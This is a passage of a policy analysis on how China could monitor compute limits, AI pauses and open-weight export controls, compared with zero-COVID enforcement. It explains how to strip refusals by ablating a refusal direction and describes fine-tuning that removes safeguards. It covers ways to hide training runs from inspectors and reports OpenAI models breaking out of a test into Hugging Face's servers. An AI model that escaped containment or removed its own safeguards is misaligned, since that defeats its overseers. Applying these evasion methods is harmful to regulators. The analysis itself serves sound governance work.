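The cost and concentration of the equipment give Beijing better evidence. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, 29,000 of them would come to about $2.3 billion, which a company would find hard to leave out of its accounts. There are also few suitable sites. According to Global Times, China had 42 large AI computing clusters at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used satellite pictures of cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars to work out when Huawei's buildings opened. Beijing has better satellites than a research group can rent, and it also has the right to enter the buildings.

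A list of large clusters doesn't show which ones are training models and which are serving customers. For that, officials would need records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, which show which team used how many chips and for how long. A company could alter these records, so inspectors would want to check them against power use and network traffic, which the grid and telecoms companies could report independently of the developer. A cluster that serves customers usually uses less power at night, when they ask fewer questions, and sends a steady flow of data outside the building. A long training run tends to use power steadily around the clock and exchange most of its data inside the building. Inspectors could use an unusual pattern to decide which clusters to investigate, though it wouldn't prove that a run had broken a limit.

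Inspectors would find a pause easier to check than a limit, because any long run on a large cluster would be suspect, however much computation it used. Under a limit, they would have to establish the total computation used to train each model. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ would look almost the same as one of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A developer could also stop a run at the limit and continue it months later under another project's name, so inspectors would need to know which earlier model each run started from.

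### Why a fixed limit weakens

The amount of computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI research which found that the efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, efficiency improves eightfold in two years, so a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, or about 3,600 chips running for 100 days on 5 megawatts. Over the same two years, the gain would be about threefold at the slow end of the range and nearly thirtyfold at the fast end. Regulators can't know the rate in advance, so they would have to lower the limit often, against the wishes of every company just below it.

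Distributing a training run across several sites could also hide its size. A developer that divided the 100-day run equally among four data centres would need about 7,200 chips and 10 megawatts at each. The run would still break the limit, since the total computation would be the same, or a little higher because slower links between sites waste time, but no single site would look large enough to matter. Officials could address this by applying the limit to the model and holding its developer responsible for all the computing that went into it, provided they also had reports from every site.

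Developers now often spend computing on reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. The model attempts tasks many times, and the successful attempts guide further training. Much of the computing goes into producing those attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. This work doesn't need such fast links between all the chips, so a developer could do part of it in the half-empty local centres that are useless for initial training. A rule would have to specify whether computing used for the attempts counts towards the 10²⁶ FLOP limit. Excluding it would let developers greatly improve a model after reaching the limit, while including it would require inspectors to separate it from commercial traffic on the same machines.

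A limit on training doesn't restrict the computing power used to run a finished model, which can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it work longer or runs many copies together. AI agents have caused a surge in the amount of text that Chinese models process, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026), which drew on a report by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur. The more chips a developer uses to serve customers, the more it could switch to training at short notice.

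Beijing could lower the limit every year to keep up. But a limit low enough to catch a 3,600-chip run would cover many smaller data centres as well as the few dozen large clusters, and officials get most of their information about the smaller ones from the companies and local governments that operate them.

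## Open-weight models and the limits of later restraint

Chip counts and power readings can help officials detect a model only while its developer is training it. Many Chinese developers then release the model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. No government can recall it after that, so any restraint on the model itself has to come before publication. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on China's most capable models, but gave open-weight releases one of the easiest routes through them.

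### What a release hands over

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that its developer set during training. Published weights are just files, and their size is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Inspectors who could find a large training run would have almost no chance of finding everyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to South Reviews' *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) ("No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to run the model, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

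Copies also spread faster than anyone can remove them. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests reached only some of the copies.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Political censorship is the safeguard that Chinese regulators care about most. Perplexity, an American search company, removed it from DeepSeek's R1 by fine-tuning the model on about 40,000 prompts so that it would answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Perplexity published its version in February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out.

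Removing a model's refusals can take even less work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models, including several of Alibaba's Qwen models. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, r, associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from every activation:

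new activation = activation − (activation · r) × r

Here r has length 1, and the dot product measures how much of the activation points along r. The models mostly stopped refusing, while their other abilities barely changed. A user can make the change permanent by editing the weights in the same way, with no further training.

An open-weight release leaves out the chips, the engineers and usually the training data. Someone with only the weights can misuse or adapt the model, but can't train a much larger successor without tens of thousands of chips.

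### The leading Chinese models and their users

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the world's open-weight models in early December 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Its main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen models. But Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights.

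Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If that average still holds, anyone can download a Chinese model with a dangerous ability roughly seven months after an American laboratory finds that ability in its newest model, which leaves governments little time to negotiate.

People can run a downloaded model without contacting its developer, so nobody can count its users. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve millions of people and automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly.

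In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that companies would need years to remove the models later, even if they wanted to.

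### The case for openness

Xi listed openness first among his proposals at the World AI Conference in July 2026, ahead of managing risk. He called on countries to "encourage open source development and cooperative sharing". In a July episode of the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer noted that the order of such lists often indicates priority, and concluded that Beijing did not intend to retreat from open source.

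China has a strong commercial reason to keep exporting open models. Schaefer pointed out that earlier Chinese successes abroad had to compete with established American companies, as the shopping sites Temu and Shein did with Amazon. Many businesses want cheap AI that they can run and control themselves, and few American models meet that demand. Schaefer thinks a permanent export ban on open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had abroad. The demand may last longest in poorer countries, where start-ups and public bodies can't afford American subscriptions.

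Officials present the release of open-weight models as generosity. In answers carried by CCTV News, the commerce ministry's spokesperson linked open source to shared prosperity and promised to help developing countries build their own AI. The laboratories have their own motives. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing work earns respect and attracts talented people.

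A recent incident also supports a safety argument for openness. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, they entered Hugging Face's servers. The company's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but those models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a company studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead, Schaefer said.

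One reply is that defenders need access to capable models, but this doesn't require giving everyone the weights. A developer can give trusted organisations a less restricted version online and withdraw it if someone abuses it. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, and Hugging Face might have waited days for an answer during an attack.

The commercial argument is stronger against a ban than against a delay. A few weeks of testing before each release would do a Chinese developer little commercial harm if its Chinese rivals had to wait too. A developer that waited alone would lose more ground, so the state has a reason to set the delay rather than leave it to the companies.

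Beijing also has selfish reasons to be careful. Schaefer said attackers could turn a Chinese model against China's own infrastructure, or use it abroad and leave China with the blame. With a closed model, the developer could at least switch off the service.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its newest model less dangerous before publishing it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

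The model therefore failed 19% of the test's tasks instead of 9.5%. But the score without the removal was 57.5 points above the predecessor's, and removing the material took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. This is probably because breaking into a system uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that reads code well and notices mistakes can find many weaknesses without having studied attacks.

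Filtering the training data still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to extract. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method probably suits biological weapons better than hacking, because a biological attack requires particular facts that are missing from most other text.

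Moonshot's choice is good evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory will give up some ability for safety, and that a regulator could ask others to do the same. But the model kept much of its ability, scoring 81%. Moonshot released it online on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now download it.

### Announcement No. 48

The government had been considering controls on such releases since at least July, when the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's export controls, was discussing them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Schaefer's account of the report, the talks covered limits on sending weights and training data abroad, and a possible ban on Chinese companies using foreign factories to make the chips they design.

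In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests, as South Reviews set them out:

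- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 pass the second test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to pass it but is in the top ten, according to the magazine.

The tests overlap less than they might seem to. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and a common estimate of the computation needed to train one is:

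total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data

A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the first threshold, even if it has two trillion parameters in total. Fixed thresholds become less effective as methods improve, whereas the ranking test would always cover the top ten, though the ministries would have to choose which ranking to use.

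Under separate entries, China would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in its data-security law, and of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

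How strictly the draft treats a restricted model depends mostly on how the model leaves China. The table combines the official announcement with the spokesperson's explanations in Xinhua.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
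| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On other servers abroad, as a local installation | Export controls apply, with no general promise of an automatic licence |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") makes the same distinction between past open releases, which are exempt, and future ones, which get automatic licences. The spokesperson called the automatic process 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". MOFCOM also promised easier treatment for chip production abroad, which it had reportedly considered banning in July. The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand, which may explain the change.

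One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any listed technology, and this includes exports already under way. The duty applies to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put a foreign party in control, and any other case MOFCOM specifies. Companies mainly have to identify themselves and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale to one foreign customer better than an open-weight release, which has no single recipient or destination and is free.

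By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Zhipu's weights for GLM-5.3 became public within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The new procedure slowed releases little, if at all. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December.

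### A gate for trade or for safety

The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls, saying that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups might obtain tools for attacking critical systems and that China wanted AI to remain under human control. But the licensing rules fit that reason badly. A foreign hospital might have to wait for a licence to install a restricted model on its own servers, while a developer could get an automatic licence to publish the same model to the whole world. Rules meant mainly to prevent misuse would have been stricter for publication than for the hospital.

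The rules make more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology that isn't public. South Reviews traces them to the Manus case and describes a new phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. In its account, the State Council's rules on overseas investment, in force since 1 July, control what companies do, while the catalogue lists the technologies they may not freely take abroad. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasise national security and keeping core technology at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with Washington.

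The catalogue has served that purpose before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to it. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in the sale.

Even so, Beijing could turn the same procedure into a safety check without waiting for a general AI law. The draft settles a question Schaefer raised in July, whether posting weights online counts as an export. The ministries evidently think it does, since the draft requires an automatic licence for open releases. MOFCOM could end automatic licensing for models above one of the three thresholds and require test results with each application. China's regulations on technology trade already give the ministries 30 working days to decide on ordinary licences, which would be long enough for a first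 round of tests.

The entry on malicious code might have a stronger effect, because no licence is available for a prohibited technology. A general model that writes working attack software could arguably fall under that entry. If MOFCOM agreed, it could block the release of a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would hardly affect frontier laboratories if MOFCOM applied it only to specialised tools.

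In July, Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let developers offer a new open model online at once but require them to pass a security assessment before publishing the weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after offering the model online. This resembles what Schaefer predicted, but developers often stagger releases for their own reasons, and no public evidence connects the delay to MOFCOM.

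Two weaknesses would remain. MOFCOM and the science ministry would depend on bodies such as CAICT for test results. An export rule also doesn't directly cover a release inside China, and weights posted on a public Chinese website will soon be copied abroad. To close that gap, the CAC would have to make publishing weights enough on its own to require model filing.

### What each commitment could still achieve

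A requirement to test models is much less effective once the weights are public. If testers find a dangerous ability a month later, officials can make Chinese websites and cloud companies remove the model, and can warn everyone else, but foreign users will keep their copies. Testing therefore has to happen before release and has to measure what users could do after changing the model, so testers should remove its refusals and fine-tune it themselves.

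Regulators should also allow for later improvements to a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined methods such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools. Most of these methods improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that only just passes a test in January might be well past the danger level by June. Regulators would therefore have to build a safety margin into the pass mark for open-weight models. They could do without that margin for a closed service, because they can test it again and order changes.

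A compute limit remains more useful after weights are published. Developers who download them would still need the 29,000 chips for another run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so officials could still stop the next large model. But developers can build on each other's work. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and one company publishes a model that took 0.9 × 10²⁶. A second company downloads it and trains it for another 0.5 × 10²⁶. The resulting model has received 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, although neither company exceeded the limit.

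Officials could count the computation used to train a published model towards the total for any model adapted from it, wherever the original training took place. But then a start-up that slightly adapted a published model for use in hospitals might break the law if the original was just below the limit. A sensible rule might ignore small additions, such as anything below 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about what 290 chips would do in 100 days. Developers could still exploit a published model without its computation being counted, by training a new model on its answers.

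A development pause can't withdraw abilities that are already public. If China halted frontier training tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still score 81% on the hacking test, and thousands of users outside the ten or so leading companies could keep improving it. The pause would prevent a more capable successor, so its value depends heavily on when it starts. A pause that began before an open model could help someone make a biological weapon might keep that ability out of circulation while it lasted, but one that began afterwards could only stop the problem from getting worse.

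Advance notice would also be risky. A developer that expected a halt might rush to publish a finished model, either to win users or to avoid wasting the work. Beijing would therefore have to freeze new weight releases, including those already in preparation, on the same day it stopped training. Announcement No. 48 is a useful precedent because its registration requirement took effect on the day of publication and covered exports that companies had already started.

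## Zero-COVID and how long maximum enforcement can last

A pause that started overnight would still have to last for months or years. The hardest recent test of how long the party-state can sustain enforcement was zero-COVID, its policy of stamping out every coronavirus outbreak. The policy ran from the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 to 7 December 2022 and affected the daily lives of 1.4 billion people. Xi took personal credit for it and told officials to fight anyone who questioned it. It is therefore probably close to the most that the Chinese state can compel.

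### How officials enforced it

City governments relied mainly on lockdowns, digital surveillance and the "grid" system, which divides neighbourhoods into small areas and assigns workers to each, according to Ren's *Urban China and COVID-19* (2021). *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts the planned workforce at up to 1.4 million. Before the pandemic, grid workers checked street lamps and settled neighbours' disputes. Wang Rui, a grid worker in Quzhou, had expected an easy job but ended up enforcing zero-COVID and routinely working weekends, according to Sixth Tone's *Meet the Grassroots Officials on the Front Lines of COVID Zero*.

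Residents also carried a health code on their phones. A green code let them into public places, while a red one barred them from transport and meant quarantine. To keep the codes up to date, cities tested people every few days. By May 2022 China had 153,000 technicians in 13,000 institutions who could process nearly 57 million sample tubes a day, according to Xinhua's *China able to conduct nearly 57 mln nucleic acid testings daily* (2022). Each tube could hold samples from up to ten people, so in theory this was enough to test two-fifths of the population daily. Actual testing was lower, at about 119 million tests a day between April and June 2022, or 10.8 billion in total, according to a Soochow Securities estimate reported in The China Project's *No more easy money from mass testing despite COVID zero*.

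Officials who let the virus spread risked their careers. Their superiors punished about 3,000 officials in or near Wuhan in the first four months of 2020. In August 2022, superiors dismissed or reprimanded more than 100 officials in Tibet, which had had one imported case in the previous two and a half years, as Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post.

Guo and Grépin (2024), in *Battle to Survive*, tested whether such punishments changed other officials' behavior. They collected 131 state-media reports of punished officials, grouped them into eight waves, and compared the waves with an index that scores each province's containment measures from 0 to 100. In three of the eight waves, provinces where nobody had yet lost a post immediately tightened their rules by 1.3 to 3.2 points, a small change on an index that averaged 62. Alarm about the virus could have caused both the punishments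 and the tightening, although the results held when the researchers left out provinces with new outbreaks.

Guo and Grépin also found that financial help for residents fell at the start of three waves. State media had reported no punishments for giving too little help, so officials had little reason to spend scarce money on it.

### Two good years

For two years the policy worked as intended. By August 2021, China had gone more than six months without a COVID death, according to Fortune (2021). The economy had recovered, and most of the burden fell on the few cities that had an outbreak at any one time. The early lockdowns also cut deaths from other causes by 4.6%, according to a study of death records covering a quarter of the population, summarised by Medical Xpress (2021). Cleaner air, fewer accidents and less influenza may explain this.

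*Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* used internet searches related to mourning and funerals to estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people died than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. Search counts are a rough guide to deaths, but other evidence also gives no sign that a large epidemic went unnoticed in those years.

### What Wuhan's doctors knew

The policy's success came after a serious failure. Since the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had been building an online system for doctors to report dangerous diseases directly to the national disease-control centre. In July 2019 health officials rehearsed a response to an imported infectious disease. The centre's director, George Gao, had said that spring that he was "very confident" China would not see another outbreak like SARS.

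According to *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026), Gao learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December 2019. The reporting system worked technically, but in practice local disease-control centres answered to local health commissions and governments, which wanted to handle the outbreak themselves and keep people calm. Officials investigated or punished doctors who shared warnings, including Li Wenliang.

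The problem was misjudgment as well as suppression. Several laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome within days, but officials and experts assumed that most patients had caught it at an animal market and underestimated how easily it spread between people. The lockdown began 24 days after Gao heard the news. Beijing later punished only local officials, as a China Leadership Monitor essay on the crisis noted.

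China has since tried to correct this. Laws passed in 2025 protect people who report outbreaks and let officials treat a disease as one of the most dangerous kind before they know its cause. In February 2026 the government added rewards for the first person to report a major outbreak. Yang thinks the legal changes took so long partly because the leadership was celebrating zero-COVID, which made it awkward to examine how the outbreak had begun.

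Those protections cover disease, so an AI engineer who saw a model evade its controls would face much the same choice as Wuhan's doctors about whether to report it. The first official to hear about it might work for a city that had invested in the company.

### Excess and fraud

Once Beijing had made its priorities clear, many local officials went further than it asked. They could lose their posts over one missed case, but seldom over an unnecessary week of lockdown. In April 2022 the central government required international arrivals to spend 14 days in quarantine and 7 more under monitoring, while Shenyang, a city in the north-east, required 28 days of quarantine and 28 of monitoring. According to The Diplomat (2022), some neighbourhood committees reportedly extended lockdowns against official guidelines, and some officials put up barricades or killed pets.

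In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned bank customers' health codes red for reasons unrelated to disease. The customers were trying to get their savings back from several rural banks that had frozen online withdrawals. Investigators counted 1,317 affected customers, 871 of them outside Henan, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Two officials in the city's epidemic command centre had given the order. One lost his posts, the other was demoted, and three people who had carried out the order received demerits. Weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again, as Feng reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022).

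Testing firms had a different temptation, because cities paid them for each result. In the spring of 2022, Beijing police detained 31 employees of three laboratories, accusing them of forging results and manipulating data to raise profits, according to Fortune (2022). One of the laboratories had issued results for more tests than it had performed. The Party's anti-corruption agency then investigated three district health officials who were supposed to supervise that laboratory, according to Caixin's *Beijing Health Officials Probed for Covid Testing Fraud* (2022). Caixin's *Shenzhen Nucleus Gene Lab Found to Report False Covid Test Results* (2022) reported that a laboratory in Lanzhou had recorded negative results for people who had tested positive.

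By July, national investigators had told 238 laboratories to correct their practices and had struck off 15 (Lin, 2022, *China Finds Over 250 Covid-19 Testing Labs to Not Be Fit*). False readings had also undermined Beijing's pollution targets, but a false negative was harder to hide for long because the patient could infect others who then tested positive elsewhere.

### Omicron and the bill

The Omicron variant made the policy far more expensive. On 28 March 2022, Shanghai began a lockdown that was meant to last nine days. According to Sixth Tone, it continued until the end of May and kept 25 million people at home, but more than 600,000 still caught the virus. In April the bank Nomura estimated that 373 million people in 45 cities were under some form of lockdown, as Bangkok Post's *Lockdowns affecting 373 million Chinese* reported. Those cities produced 40% of the country's output, and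 the economy barely grew that quarter.

Local governments paid most of the direct costs. Twenty provinces disclosed spending a total of at least 352 billion yuan on containment in 2022, according to Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (2023). Guangdong spent 146.8 billion yuan over three years, more than the initial capital of China's national chip fund (CNN, 2023). Still, the 20 provinces' total was just over 1% of all Chinese public spending in 2022. The lost business probably hurt more, at a time when local governments' income from land sales and similar sources was down by nearly 27%.

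By November the controls were failing as well. Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China*, estimated that cases were doubling every 4.7 days while zero-COVID was still in force. With no controls, each infected person passed the virus to about 3.13 others. An outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one, so the controls had to prevent at least this share of infections:

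1 − 1 ÷ 3.13 ≈ 68%

Goldberg and colleagues estimate the actual reduction in transmission at about 56%. China's controls were the strictest in the world, but the epidemic was still growing.

### Three weeks in November

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, reconstructed the decision to end the policy from official documents. On 10 November, soon after the Party congress that gave Xi a third term, the Politburo Standing Committee approved twenty measures to loosen the rules slightly, but still promised to keep to zero-COVID "unswervingly". Daily cases then reached a record 31,444, and Nomura estimated that areas producing a fifth of national output were under lockdown, according to the South China Morning Post.

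Late that month a fire in a residential block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed the alleged sealing of the compound. Tens of thousands protested in major cities and on some 75 campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022). Residents elsewhere refused to stay locked in. The Fairbank Center's *What made China’s citywide lockdowns possible and how did they backfire?* describes an online guide explaining that neighbourhood organisations and property managers had no legal power to confine anyone.

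On 27 November a front-page commentary in *People's Daily* defended zero-COVID. The next day, a commentary under the same pen name did not mention it. Pei infers from this and other clues that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting on the 27th. On 7 December the government dropped nearly all the controls.

The government had prepared for almost none of the consequences of ending zero-COVID. Hospitals were soon overwhelmed and fever medicine ran short. Vaccination still protected some people against severe illness, but Goldberg and colleagues estimate that less than 0.1% of the population had immunity to Omicron infection. A forecast published in May had projected 1.55 million deaths over six months if the virus spread unchecked, and included advice on how to reopen more safely. Pei argues that local officials did not dare to act on such advice. Xi had said repeatedly that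 zero-COVID would continue, so an official who stocked up on medicine or hospital beds might have looked disloyal.

Official case counts soon stopped reflecting the spread of the virus. Laboratories did 150 million tests on 9 December but 280,000 on 23 January, according to China CDC's *COVID-19 Clinical and Surveillance Data*. On 23 December, around the peak, the health commission reported 4,128 new cases. Goldberg and colleagues, using an online survey of symptoms, estimated that the virus infected 97% of the population in December. China CDC's chief epidemiologist estimated that about 80% had been infected by mid-January.

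Researchers had to estimate the deaths indirectly. Most of the figures below come from a review, *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The figure from a model of the virus's spread comes from *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected in normal times.

| Evidence | Period | Estimated deaths |
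|---|---|---|
| Official count of COVID deaths in hospitals | 9 December to 30 January | About 81,000 |
| Internet searches about mourning and funerals | December to February | 713,000 excess deaths |
| Obituaries from academic institutions, applied to city dwellers | December and January | 917,000 excess deaths (range 425,000 to 1.45 million) |
| National survey about deaths in the family | December and January | 1.35 million excess deaths |
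| Model of the virus's spread | December to February | 1.41 million COVID deaths (range 1.14 to 1.73 million) |
| Searches and obituaries, for people aged 30 and over | December and January | 1.87 million excess deaths (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) |

Much of the disagreement concerns how many people would have died anyway. The search study used a baseline of 2.2 million deaths in three months, while the study with the highest estimate used 1.3 million in two. Fung and colleagues judged all the national excess-death estimates to be at high risk of bias, and had more confidence in two studies that used death records from parts of Shanghai. In one district, 20,990 people died in eleven weeks, compared with the roughly 7,650 the researchers had expected. *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises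 a separate study of death notices for members of the Chinese elite. That study's figure of 1.44 million deaths among over-65s was offered as a lower bound, because the elite had better medical care than most people.

A toll of between one and two million deaths seems most likely. The policy may still have saved lives overall. If the search study's figures are right, it prevented 1.48 million deaths before the exit, about 767,000 more than the number of deaths that followed. A slower exit would probably have saved more lives.

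### Protest, money or the virus

Some analysts credit the protesters with the policy change. One expert quoted in South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* thought that loosening the rules was Beijing's best way to calm them, since few were attacking the Party itself. But The Diplomat's *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) points out that the easing began before the protests and concludes that they at most sped it up. The Spectator noted that Xinhua's later history of the decision also starts with the meeting of 10 November. That version suits leaders who would not want to seem to have given in to protesters.

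In January 2023, the state news agency Xinhua gave two reasons for ending zero-COVID: the virus had become hard to eliminate, and trying to eliminate it was a growing burden on society. Pei largely agrees. He thinks the policy's burden and failure were already pushing Xi towards a gradual exit, that the end of the Party congress removed the main political reason to wait, and that the protests made the exit immediate.

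The loss of control over the virus probably mattered most. Beijing had accepted severe disruption in the spring, when it could still hope to bring Shanghai's cases back to zero. By December it was accepting similar disruption for a goal it could no longer reach. Goldberg and colleagues estimate about a million new infections on 7 December alone, though this depends on their assumption that the virus spread at least as fast after the first easing of restrictions as before it. Without the protests, Beijing might have kept the policy for a few more weeks, but it is hard to see how it could have done so until spring.

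### How a development pause would differ

An AI pause would take far less money and staff to sustain than zero-COVID did. It would need inspectors at a few dozen computing clusters instead of large numbers of neighbourhood workers. The companies would lose a great deal, but the state could compensate them for less than the provinces spent on testing and quarantine. The burden would fall on about ten developers and their investors, who are unlikely to protest in the streets. Zero-COVID was at its most intense for about nine months, from March to December 2022. A pause could probably last longer than that if the leadership remained convinced it was necessary.

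Success would be much harder to measure for AI restraint than it was for zero-COVID. Officials could see each city's daily case count, and a hidden outbreak would eventually fill a hospital. A forbidden training run would have no such visible effect, so Beijing would have to judge officials by indirect measures such as the number of inspections or idle chips. Officials could improve those figures without stopping the training that mattered.

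It is less clear that local officials would enforce AI limits too harshly. Under zero-COVID, they locked down whole cities because Beijing punished leniency, which new infections exposed, and seldom punished excess. With AI, they would have local companies to protect and less fear of being caught, so they seem more likely to be quietly lenient at first. That could change quickly if Beijing discovered a secret training run and dismissed a mayor over it. Other cities might then shut down university experiments and ordinary commercial services to be safe. The Henan case suggests that officials could also abuse the power to cut off a company's computing by using it to settle an unrelated dispute.

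A pause could also fail as zero-COVID did, by no longer achieving its purpose. If foreign laboratories kept training models, or if cheaper methods let small groups reach the same abilities, China would bear the burden of a pause that no longer prevented anything. The experience of 2022 suggests that Chinese leaders would defend the policy until shortly before they dropped it.

Such an ending would itself be dangerous. Ten companies would restart at once, with rested engineers, better methods and perhaps more chips, and regulators might have no new tests ready because preparing for the end had looked like doubting the policy. An agreement could reduce that risk by stating from the start when or on what conditions the pause would end and which tests must be in place first, so that officials could prepare openly. Foreign governments should still not expect much warning from Beijing's public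 statements, since the *People's Daily* published a commentary defending zero-COVID only a day before one that didn't mention it.

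## Whether limits would bind the military and the security services

The agencies that regulate AI in China have no authority over its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so a military laboratory could keep training models even if inspectors kept every company's training clusters idle for years. This risk is reduced for now because the PLA seems to get its best models from the companies that a civilian limit would restrain. But that dependence also gives officers a reason to oppose a limit or ask for an exemption.

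### Who gives the orders

The PLA belongs to the Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. MIIT and the NDRC report to the State Council, which can't command troops. Even the Ministry of National Defence mostly handles relations with foreign armed forces. The Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, are formally part of the government, although Party bodies direct much of their work. The CAC could in theory inspect these two ministries, but it would have to ask them to reveal their secrets, and they rank at least as high as it does.

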